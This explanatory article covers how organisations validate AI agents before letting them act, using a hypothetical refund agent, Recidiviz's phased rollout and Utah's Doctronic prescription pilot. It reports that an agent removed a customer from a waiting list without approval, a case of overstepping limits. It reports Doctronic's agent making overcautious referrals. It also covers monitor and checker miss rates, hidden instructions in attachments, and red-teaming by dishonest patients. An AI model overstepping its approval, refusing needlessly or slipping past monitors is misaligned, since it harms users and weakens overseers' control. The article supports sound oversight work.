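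### Sharing the work with a second AI model

A second model could share the work of review, since it doesn't tire. Anthropic ran its automatic checker on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that its testers had seen. The checker blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the checker allowed, so 110 got past both. The catch rate doesn't show how many harmless commands the checker would block.

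The retailer should test a second model on cases that people have already judged, including the planted errors (for example, the same 50 given to the staff). The model must not see the people's verdicts.

| | Model catches | Model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff catch | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Staff miss | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The model catches more than the staff do, and together they catch 45. Dropping the staff would still be a mistake, because they catch half of what the model misses. The retailer also runs the model on the 564 recommendations that matched the reference decision. If the model flags 28 of these, staff can manage the extra reading, but if it flags 280, it saves very little work.

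The checking model can then share the review of a class of cases with staff if it catches at least as many planted errors in that class as they do and raises few false alarms. The retailer keeps the model on a fixed version and repeats the test whenever the agent or the checking model changes. It makes sense to start with low-value claims covered by fixed rules and leave judgements about damage or exceptions to people.

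Having people read only the cases that the model flags would save the most time. *Independent real-world application of a clinical-grade automated prostate cancer detection system* simulated this with Paige Prostate. A pathologist would need 19.6 hours to read all 579 slides, but 6.77 hours to read only the 200 from tissue samples that the program found suspicious. The researchers considered this approach because the program's all-clears for whole patients had been so reliable in their study. But nobody would then look at the other 379 slides, so the hospital would have no way of noticing if the program began to miss cancers.

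At the refunds desk, reviewers would not read the cases on which the agent and the second model agree, but both models may be wrong in the same way. They read the same case record, so a false entry in the courier's system can mislead both, and models trained on similar text may misread the same clause. Both might also follow an instruction hidden in a customer's attachment. A second model from a different supplier may share fewer of the agent's weaknesses, but it would still read the same false entry.

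Planted errors reveal only part of this problem, because people can plant only mistakes they know about. Staff therefore need to keep deciding a random sample of the cases on which both models agree, without seeing either answer. The sample has to be large, because even if 60 cases contain no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Errors that also deceive the staff may be discovered later, for example when a parcel turns up, and people can then plant similar ones.

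## Deciding whether the agent may act

By the end of the trial, the invented retailer has scored the agent's recommendations, traced its evidence, tested its explanations and estimated how many errors the reviewers missed. To decide whether the agent may pay refunds, the retailer collects the results in one decision file and compares them with a gate, a set of conditions it wrote before the trial.

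### The decision file

The file should let someone who took no part in the trial check the numbers and disagree with the conclusion. The invented retailer's file might contain these entries.

| Item | The refund agent's entry |
|---|---|
| Results by case class, with 95% upper limits | Under $50: no serious errors in 320 (0.93%). $50 or more: ten in 280 (about 6%) |
| Every serious error and its cause | Ten entries, such as the headphones (the agent searched by name) and the coffee machine (it ignored the value limit) |
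| Evidence and explanation findings | Correct decisions that relied on the wrong record, and 12 refusals "for lateness" that stayed the same when the date changed |
| Policy findings | Ten late requests that await the manager's ruling |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 35 of 50 planted errors (70%) |
| Write-path test | Pass or fail, including a duplicate claim and a payment that times out |
| Undo and stop | Who can cancel a payment or cut the agent off, and how long it took in a rehearsal |
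| Decision-maker | The finance director, by name |

The file lists causes because they affect what the retailer should do next. If one faulty search produced all ten serious errors, one repair may remove them. If each had a different cause, the agent probably has more faults that the trial didn't reveal.

The retailer also has to rehearse stopping the agent. An engineer revokes the agent's payment credentials while test refunds are waiting, and records how many still go through. Undoing a payment is harder, but the retailer can hold each refund for a day so that staff can cancel it before the money goes out.

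Some actions cannot be undone. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about an agent that had taken unexpected actions for its user. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, the agent removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not reverse the removal. An organisation should look for irreversible actions before it connects the agent to the live system.

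The decision-maker needs enough independence to say no. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, written for banks, describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, the independence to stay objective and the standing to change things. The invented retailer's finance director is accountable for the losses and gains nothing from the launch. She may not approve an agent that failed a condition, since that would make the conditions optional, but she may reject one that met them all, for example because she distrusts the sample.

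### How the limits follow from the harm

Like the error grades, the limits have to be in writing before the trial, so that nobody can choose ones that the agent has already met. The retailer can calculate a limit for serious errors from the loss it is willing to bear:

p = L / (n × h × (1 − r))

Here p is the highest acceptable error rate, L the acceptable loss per week, n the number of requests per week, h the loss from one error, and r the share of errors that staff can reverse in time. If the retailer will accept losing $800 a week on 400 requests of up to $200 and expects to reverse no errors in time, p is 800 / (400 × 200), or 1%.

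Suppose holding refunds for a day would let staff cancel half of the wrong ones. The limit would rise to 2%, and the retailer would need only 149 clean cases instead of 299 to meet it. A good way to undo mistakes can therefore save more reviewing than it adds, but the retailer first has to show that staff catch half of the wrong refunds within a day.

The formula assumes that errors arrive at a steady rate. If a dishonest customer discovers a story that always gets the agent to pay, the losses in one weekend could exceed any in the trial, so the retailer also caps the total the agent can pay in a day. The formula is also a poor guide when errors harm people in ways that money can't repair.

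It isn't always obvious whether an action is reversible. IMDA contrasts a meeting, which an agent can easily reschedule, with an email to someone outside the organisation. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers obligations, such as a contract or a sale. A wrong refusal may not be fully reversible, because the customer could have bought a replacement elsewhere by the time the retailer pays.

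### Why a good average can't make up for a failure

The conditions guard against different harms, so combining the results into one score would let excellent accuracy offset a weak result elsewhere. For example, if the write-path test shows that the payment system pays duplicate claims twice, a 99% accuracy rate would not recover any of that money.

Averaging across case classes can hide a high error rate in one class. Suppose an agent makes four serious errors in 1,000 requests, all four among the 50 requests for $150 to $200, the most expensive class. The upper confidence limit on its overall error rate is about 0.9%, so it meets the 1% target. But it made serious errors on 8% of the requests in the most expensive class, so the agent has to meet the target in each class separately.

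Requiring every condition to pass also makes it more likely that a good agent will be rejected. If a good agent has a 92% chance of passing each of six conditions, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all six is about 61%. The retailer should therefore include only conditions that it would stop the agent from acting for failing. It can record everything else in the file without setting a limit.

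### Recidiviz's gates

Recidiviz is a US nonprofit that builds software for prisons, probation and parole. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes how Recidiviz releases Meetings, a tool that transcribes face-to-face meetings and organises the important information. The tool drafts records and doesn't act on them, but a false statement in a record can affect a person's housing, access to programmes or liberty.

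Reviewers give each output one of three grades. A BAD output could lead to the wrong official response, for example by stating that a client uses drugs when the client said the opposite. A PARTIAL output has at least one significant inaccuracy, such as a task assigned to the wrong person, that causes trouble or reduces trust but doesn't risk a wrong official response. A GOOD output is broadly accurate, with at most the small distortions expected from a human notetaker.

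The tool then moves through four phases.

| Phase | Officers and case managers testing it | Review | Weekly cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | People review 100% within two business days | 20 meetings |
| 2. Limited unsupervised | Up to 5 | People review 100%, with automated review in parallel | 50 meetings |
| 3. Capped unsupervised | Up to 10, with their full caseloads | People review 10%, including every flagged output | 200 meetings |
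| 4. General availability | Up to 20 | People review a statistically meaningful sample, and automated review covers 100% | None |

The automated reviewer is a second AI system, which Recidiviz trains and checks against the human reviewers' grades. To reach the next phase, the tool must keep its BAD and PARTIAL rates within limits that become stricter each time. A sustained rise in errors sends it back to the previous phase, and Recidiviz keeps criteria for moving it back even after full release. People then still review every output flagged BAD or PARTIAL and a sample of those graded GOOD.

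Inagaki also says that good average results don't offset harm to an individual. If the tool misrepresents what a person said and that person ends up at the wrong custody level, Recidiviz counts it as a failure, however well the tool works for everyone else.

Recidiviz doesn't publish values for its limits or define how long a rise in errors must last, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the gates are. To show a BAD rate below 1%, Recidiviz would need 299 clean meetings, which would take 15 weeks at the cap of 20 a week or six weeks at the cap of 50.

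Phase 3 is less reassuring than its volume suggests. People read 10 percent of the 200 meetings each week, or 20, including all the flagged ones. If the automated reviewer flags 12, people read only eight that it passed. At that rate, reading 299 passed meetings would take about 37 weeks, so evidence about what the automated reviewer misses would accumulate slowly while many more people depended on it.

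The hypothetical retailer can copy Recidiviz's caps and its return to an earlier phase, but it can't start at the same point. An officer can correct a draft, and a review two days later may still be in time, but by then the money from a refund is usually gone. The retailer therefore needs a full period in which the agent only recommends refunds before the first capped payments.

### Working through the refund decision

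The refund agent fails the gate, which requires evidence that its serious error rate is below 1%. It made ten serious errors in 600 requests, a rate of 1.7%, with an upper confidence limit of about 2.8%. To pass with 600 requests, it could have made at most one serious error.

The gate requires evidence that the agent's true error rate is below 1%, so any doubt counts against the agent. The result doesn't prove that this agent is over the limit, because an agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would make ten or more errors in about 8% of such trials. However, the reviewers probably missed about four serious errors.

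The supporter then notices that none of the ten errors was among the 320 requests for less than $50. This gives an upper limit of 0.93% on the error rate for those requests, just under the target. Could the retailer let the agent pay them?

The pattern is probably not luck. If ten errors fell at random among 600 requests, they would all miss a given group of 320 only about one time in 2,000. So the agent is probably safer on small requests than on large ones. But that doesn't show that its error rate on small requests is below 1%, which the gate requires.

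The 95% confidence in the 0.93% figure holds only if the retailer chose the class before seeing the results. An agent that makes serious errors in 1% of cases has about a 4% chance of making none in 320 cases. If someone looks through ten separate classes of that size, each with a 1% error rate, the chance that at least one shows no serious errors is about a third. Moving a class's boundary after seeing the results makes it even easier to get a class with no errors. If the smallest wrong payment was $54, anyone could do so by setting the boundary at $50.

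The trial has therefore suggested a class to test. The retailer needs about 300 fresh cases to test it, or 427 if its reviewers still catch only 70% of serious errors. About 213 of the 400 weekly requests are for less than $50, so 427 cases would arrive in about two weeks, but the retailer should still spread the sample over a month or more.

The manager also has to rule on the ten late requests first. If she upholds the 30-day limit, even one late payment of less than $50 would raise the upper limit for the small class to about 1.5%.

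### Four possible outcomes

The finance director can refuse to let the agent act at all. This makes sense if an error would do serious and permanent harm, if repairs keep failing, or if something simpler would do the job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering whether to reduce or drop low-value processes before automating them. For example, the retailer could pay every claim under $50, but this would cost up to about $3,200 a week if 30% of those claims are invalid, as in the whole sample. Paying every claim under $5 might be sensible.

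She can also have the engineers repair the agent and restart the trial. They already know that the courier tool should search by tracking number and that the refund tool should reject payments above $200. They cannot simply remove the headphones and coffee machine errors from the count, because a repaired agent can make new mistakes. Even if they did, eight errors in 600 would give an upper limit of about 2.4% on the error rate. The retailer has to collect fresh cases for the small class anyway, so it should make the repairs first and use those cases to test the repaired agent.

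If the new cases show no problems and the agent meets the other conditions, the person deciding can allow it to act on one class of cases. She should specify the action as well as the class, such as paying refunds under $50 to the card used for the purchase. Staff would still decide refusals, which had a different limit in the trial.

A case study in IMDA's framework describes a broader version of partial clearance. Dayos, a company that sells AI automation, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos first scored each type of ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, but an engineer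 must approve it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

Dayos says the change saves it $121,000 a year in licences, but the case study gives no error rates. Its classification of access requests as fully reversible is also questionable, because if the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, that person may read the contents before the access is withdrawn.

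The remaining option is to let the agent act with a person's approval of each case. For the larger refunds, the safety of this option depends on how many errors the approvers catch. Suppose that all of the roughly 14 serious errors, including the missed ones, were among the 280 larger requests, a rate of about 5%. Approvers who miss 30% of them would allow wrong payments on about 1.5% of these requests, or nearly three a week. This is still above the limit, and approvers with a queue to clear may miss more. The retailer should repair the agent before it uses approvals, and have the approvers decide the larger claims before they see the recommendation.

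If the small class passes, the retailer can begin with a weekly cap, as Recidiviz does, and recheck 200 of the agent's decisions each month. It should decide in advance when the agent must go back to only recommending, for example after three serious errors in those 200. If reviewers notice every error, an agent that makes serious errors in 0.2% of its decisions would trigger this rule in fewer than 1% of months, while an agent whose rate had risen to 3% would trigger it in about 94%.

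### Changes that reopen the question

The permission applies to the agent that the retailer tested. Inagaki notes that the underlying AI models can change unpredictably, so an error rate from last month may not hold next month. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating how agents perform when their tools, models or access to resources change.

| Change | What the retailer does |
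|---|---|
| New model or model version | Returns the agent to recommending and starts a new count in every class |
| Prompt | Reruns saved cases on the old and new versions, and starts a new count if decisions in a cleared class change |
| Tool | Repeats the permission and write-path tests, and starts a new count if the agent can now see or do something different |
| Refund policy | Reruns saved cases to find side effects, and starts a new count |
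| Wider use, such as a higher limit or a new country | Treats the addition as a new class and runs a full trial for it |

Rerunning saved cases is an easy way to tell small changes from large ones. Recidiviz runs the same test on the old and new versions of its system to see the effect of a change. If the new version of the refund agent gives the same answers as the old one on all 600 saved cases, the retailer can be 95% confident that the new version would change fewer than about 0.5% of decisions on similar cases. The retailer should also rerun the old version to allow for random variation.

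A short edit can still have large effects. A sentence that tells the agent to be friendlier to customers might also make it more likely to believe them. In May 2026, IMDA updated its framework with advice on managing changes, because even small changes can have an outsized impact, especially in complex systems.

Wider use of an agent is easy to overlook because the software doesn't change. The Federal Reserve notes that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and advises further analysis of the new use. If a manager starts sending warranty claims to the refund agent, its record on refunds is weak evidence of how it will handle the claims.

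### The cost of waiting

Validation can go on too long. A cautious retailer can always ask for another month of cases, and if its supplier replaces the model every few months, it may never finish counting cases for any one version. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes older US bank guidance as a defence against bad models and argues that its April 2026 replacement also accounts for the risk of not using models.

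Waiting uses up staff time at the invented retailer. If each of the 213 small requests takes an employee ten minutes, employees spend about 35 hours a week on them. An agent with a 1% rate of serious errors on those requests would cost the retailer at most about $107 a week. Few managers would use 35 hours of staff time to prevent that loss.

The existing process also makes mistakes, which is a better reason to let the agent act than the saving. Suppose the retailer measures its staff under ordinary conditions and finds that they wrongly pay 3% of requests. The agent's rate, corrected for what reviewers missed, is about 2.4%. Delaying the agent's use would then cause about two extra wrong payments a week, and nobody would count them against the trial. In medicine, a comparable delay could harm patients.

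People may also use untested AI tools without permission while a tested one is held back. Probation and parole officers often have caseloads of 80 to 100 people or more. Inagaki reports that many of them already use general-purpose AI tools for their notes, and that the errors often go undetected.

This argument justifies comparing the agent with the staff it would assist. If the staff can't meet the retailer's 1% limit, the retailer should reconsider that limit before the next trial. The argument doesn't justify dropping the trial, because the retailer can't know that the agent is better than the staff without measuring both.

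The retailer can limit the harm from waiting by testing the common, low-value classes of refund first and accepting a higher error rate for them, provided it decides this in advance. It should also set a final date for the decision. If the high-value class has too few cases by then, the finance director leaves those refunds with staff, and the project can go ahead with the rest.

The Federal Reserve's guidance allows for urgency in a similar way. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank may have an urgent business need to use it sooner. In that case, the Federal Reserve advises telling the people affected about the model's limitations and applying controls, such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

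### What official texts require or advise

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US released joint, non-binding guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). It recommends that organisations increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them and when to roll them back after failures.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve any high-impact action beforehand. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They should also clearly assign responsibility for errors. The guidance gives no error rates or sample sizes, so an organisation could follow it and still clear an agent to act after 20 good cases.

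Singapore launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from the country's digital ministry, describes it as guidance for organisations and stresses that people are ultimately accountable. Under IMDA's January text, organisations should require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether human oversight still works. Version 1.5, published in May and updated in June, adds that they should monitor how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. It also recommends testing before deployment whether agents carry out tasks accurately, follow policy and use tools properly, and then introducing them gradually.

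Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. A refund agent would probably fall outside it. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

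Article 14 doesn't set an error rate or require a period in which the system only makes recommendations. It also doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

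US bank regulators have the most detailed tradition of validating models, but their current guidance excludes agents. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their earlier guidance on 17 April 2026, according to the cover letter to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and advises them to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, set performance thresholds, monitor the model after approval and validate suppliers' products as well as their own.

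The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, although it adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for them. The OCC (2026), the regulator of US national banks and one of the three agencies, announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. Until the agencies issue something more specific, a bank that wants an agent to pay refunds has to write its own rules for deciding when the agent may do so.

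## How Utah reviewed an AI agent that renews prescriptions

Utah has written its own rules for when one medical agent may act. In October 2025, the state agreed to let Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors, use an agent to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Normally only licensed professionals may authorise renewals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend such rules to test an AI product. The Utah Department of Commerce described the pilot as the first state-approved US programme in which an AI system legally takes part in decisions about renewing prescriptions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

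The pilot began with the mixed form of review. A physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it, and the state also uses the physicians' decisions to evaluate the agent.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed despite the word "draft", sets out the steps. The patient opens an account, reads a notice that the service uses AI, and proves their identity through an outside verification company. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The agent reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name matches the patient's.

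Next, the agent searches Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a physician licensed in Utah. Otherwise it asks the patient about the condition being treated, how well the drug works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent changes in health, and any laboratory tests that were due. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the agent also checks a commercial database for dangerous drug combinations.

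The agent compares all this with clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also send it to a physician.

The agent may renew only about 190 listed drugs, which include common treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no injections. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an addictive painkiller. Patients must also see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

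### 250 patients or 250 prescriptions per class

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | Approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | Also how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
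| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Also patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

In phase three, physicians also analyse the referred cases every quarter, and there is a yearly review of the agent's performance and patients' outcomes.

Some early news reports gave a different rule for phase one. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relied on a Politico report, said physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. Medical Economics (2026) also reported 250 decisions per class. But the agreement twice specifies the first 250 patients and never mentions a count per class, so Doctronic's written commitment covers 250 patients in all. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, and Doctronic may follow a stricter rule voluntarily, but state officials didn't mention a count per class when they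 explained the phases in April.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that Doctronic will check a 10% sample in phase two. But the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for all 1,000 patients in that phase, and allows sampling only in phase three.

Phase one would provide very different evidence under the two readings. If each of the 250 patients renewed one prescription and physicians found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. That may be useful for faults that could affect any drug, such as misreading a label. But 250 cases spread over 190 drugs average only 1.3 per drug, and common drugs would account for most of them. If one in 500 requests were for a particular drug, there would be about a 61% chance that the 250 cases didn't include it.

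If physicians reviewed 250 prescriptions in each class, the 1.2% limit would apply to each class separately. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine broad classes, so this would take at least 2,250 reviews. Even then, a class could be too broad. The cardiovascular class includes both amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug, and flecainide, a riskier drug for irregular heartbeats, so reviewers could approve 250 cardiovascular renewals without seeing one for flecainide.

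If all 1,000 renewals in phase two were sound, the upper limit on the overall error rate would fall to about 0.3%, but there would still be only about five cases per drug. Physicians would also review each renewal after the pharmacy had received it, so some patients might already have taken an unsuitable drug. In phase three, rare errors would be harder to find. If the agent renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month with a 1% error rate and physicians reviewed 50 of them, they would see no errors in about 60% of months.

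The agreement also doesn't set the results the agent needs to move to the next phase. It lists the measures but gives no minimum agreement rate or maximum rate of serious errors. One of the measures, the share of requests that the agent approves, would rise if the agent became less careful. State officials said in April that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two, but without a threshold set in advance, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has.

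### The first five months

In May, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the main figures.

| Agent's decision | Share of requests | Physicians' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | Agreed in 91% of cases, wanted more information in 9% |
| Refer to a physician | 28% | Found the referral appropriate in 69% of cases, overcautious in 31% |

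Together, these figures mean that physicians agreed with the agent on about 85% of all requests. They thought it had referred about 9% of all requests unnecessarily. The 9% of recommended renewals that physicians questioned matter more, because an unsuitable renewal could harm the patient, while an unnecessary referral takes time. In some of those renewal cases, the physician wanted to see laboratory results first.

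Neither article gives the number of requests behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. With 100 requests, 72 of them recommended for renewal, the 95% confidence interval for the 91% agreement rate would be about 82% to 96%. With 1,000 requests, it would be 89% to 93%. If Doctronic was still reviewing its first 250 patients, the results cover at most 250 people, although some patients renewed several prescriptions.

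After the overcautious referrals, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state's AI office said in its data sheet that it was in no hurry to reduce such referrals. If Doctronic makes the agent less cautious, the 91% agreement rate will no longer apply to the agent in use, because the new version will approve cases that the old one would have referred.

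Doctronic's pre-pilot evidence is also a poor guide to renewals. Its proposal cites a company study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the agent's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Those clinicians were treating new complaints, whereas a renewal often depends on how a patient has responded to a drug over months or years.

### How 91% became 97%

When a physician questioned a renewal that the agent had recommended, a second physician reviewed the case and usually thought no further information was needed. The state also reported a higher figure, 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it.

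If the agent recommended renewal in 180 of 250 requests, the first physician would accept 164 and question 16. The second would accept about 11 of those 16, bringing the total to 175, or 97%. But if nobody rechecked the 164, the second review could only raise the agent's score, as happens whenever evaluators recheck only disagreements.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of what a second look at all 180 would have found. If the second physician was about as strict as the first, each would accept 91% of the renewals, and at least one would accept 97%. The share accepted by both would then be

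91% + 91% − 97% = 85%.

So the second physician would probably have questioned about 11 of the 164 renewals that the first accepted. This estimate would be wrong if the second physicians were more lenient than the first, or if the first physicians' doubts influenced them. Still, the same results could give an approval rate of 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether a renewal needs approval from both physicians, one chosen at random, or either of them.

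The state's April letter described further review only for cases in which the agent and the physician disagreed. The agreement and the two articles don't mention any recheck of cases in which the physician agreed with the agent. If there was none, any unsuitable renewal that both the agent and the first physician accepted counts as a success.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its Medical Licensing Board, reports that physicians agreed with the agent as often as with each other. This is consistent with the estimate above, since two equally strict physicians would give the same verdict in about 88% of cases. But agreement between physicians is a weak test of accuracy if they all lack the same information.

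### Missing medical records

Physicians used the information the agent had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but not whether the patient's kidneys have since begun to fail. A patient who forgets to mention a new diagnosis could therefore mislead both the agent and the physician.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined this problem in its *Policy Memorandum*, dated 6 May 2026. A full medical record may include laboratory results, blood pressure readings, allergies and notes from a recent hospital stay, which might record that a doctor has stopped the drug. The office acknowledges that these details matter most in long-term treatment, which the pilot covers.

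However, the office points out that many ordinary renewals rely on incomplete records. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queued requests with little individual review, and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions for patients whose records they can't see. Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. But it accepts that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, while the agent can do neither.

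The office considered requiring patients to give access to their full record or have a free video visit before a renewal. It decided against this because about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, and the requirement could exclude the patients who need the service most. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other, and note the reason if they decline.

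This compromise will show why people don't share their records, but it won't by itself show how often a record would have changed a decision. To measure that, physicians could decide a sample of cases using only the agent's information, then decide them again with the full records. The results would apply mainly to patients who have records to share.

### Explanations, drug rules and independence

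The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point for others to review. Physicians also judge the quality of the agent's clinical reasoning. But the state's published results cover the agent's decisions and do not include a separate score for its explanations. The agreement also does not require a changed-fact test, in which physicians might add a side effect to a case the agent had approved.

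The rules have also needed correction. Several Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists reviewed the drug list before launch, and Doctronic removed the drugs they thought too risky. But members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards later raised concerns about drugs that remained. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy then proposed removing flecainide and similar heart drugs.

It also proposed new steps for some other drugs. Before each renewal of apixaban or rivaroxaban (both blood thinners) or clopidogrel (which helps prevent clots), the agent would ask the patient about bleeding, recent changes in medicines and planned procedures. If any answer was yes, it would refer the patient to a physician. Patients taking these drugs would also need up-to-date laboratory results and regular physician visits.

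These proposals weaken the office's argument that full medical records mattered less because the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. In the same memorandum, the office asked for laboratory results before some renewals of drugs still on the list. According to the later slides, Doctronic removed one unnamed drug and clarified the process for others. The state should restart its count for those other drugs from the date of the change.

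The physicians who reviewed the agent's decisions worked for Doctronic, which charges $4 per renewal and hopes to expand. They may have been careful, but they were not independent. The agreement also doesn't require them to decide cases before seeing the agent's recommendations, and it doesn't mention planting errors to test whether they would catch them, so we can't tell how much of the 91% reflects the physicians' own judgement.

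The state has started an independent review of the reported data. The review would be most useful if it covered accepted renewals as well as disputed ones, and used physicians whom Doctronic doesn't pay.

### Safety reports and attempts to fool the agent

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had graded its disagreements with physicians on a published risk scale, and it rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". These results are reassuring, but they cover few patients and a short time. A patient harmed by an outdated dose may not connect the harm with the renewal, and Doctronic didn't grade errors that nobody noticed.

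An outside firm also red-teamed the agent, deliberately trying to make it fail, and found potential weaknesses when users acted dishonestly. The office concluded that the safeguards greatly reduced the risk to typical users and that the agent could not renew controlled substances.

But someone who wants a drug that a doctor has refused to renew has more reason than a typical user to lie about their symptoms, and may learn which answers get a renewal. The state should therefore report the red-team tests separately from the physicians' reviews.

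### The call to suspend the pilot

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without this reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

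The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal. It added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that Doctronic reported every month, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. Officials also invited the board to examine the data with them.

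This reply is a reasonable defence of phase one if the physicians review carefully. It is a much weaker defence of phases two and three, in which the pharmacy can fill a prescription before any physician has seen it. The American College of Physicians objected to that kind of renewal, and the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board's request for suspension. The state could have kept phase one running and promised not to start phase two until the independent review finished.

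Oversight has been another source of dispute. The Associated Press report *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026) says none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. Since the dispute, the state has formed a working group with the licensing board. It also has a wider advisory group on AI in health care, which includes doctors and Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who has criticised the pilot.

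### Who pays for a mistake

Mello's first concern is liability. In a commentary for JAMA Health Forum, she wrote that the contract was unclear about how accountable Doctronic would be if the agent's errors injured patients. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes her as saying that courts have not settled such questions, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

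The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the agent. But the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state's AI office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. The office's later slides list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements but don't give the new wording.

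The state also agreed not to discipline Doctronic's physicians merely for being the named prescriber on the agent's renewals, as long as they had no direct contact with the patient. The company's liability therefore matters more once physicians stop checking each renewal beforehand.

Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which people accept an AI system for a narrow purpose and its use then grows without the same scrutiny. She considers most of the drugs in the pilot low-risk. But Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once the agent has proved safe, and the state has asked the licensing board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots.

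Utah has already approved a second renewal agent, from Legion Health, for some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce again requires a phased review, starting with the first 250 requests. Doctronic's results would be weak evidence for that agent because it uses different software and serves patients with different risks.

### The case for faster renewals

Delaying the pilot could also harm patients. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets during that time may stop taking them. The state's AI office cites estimates that link patients' failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs.

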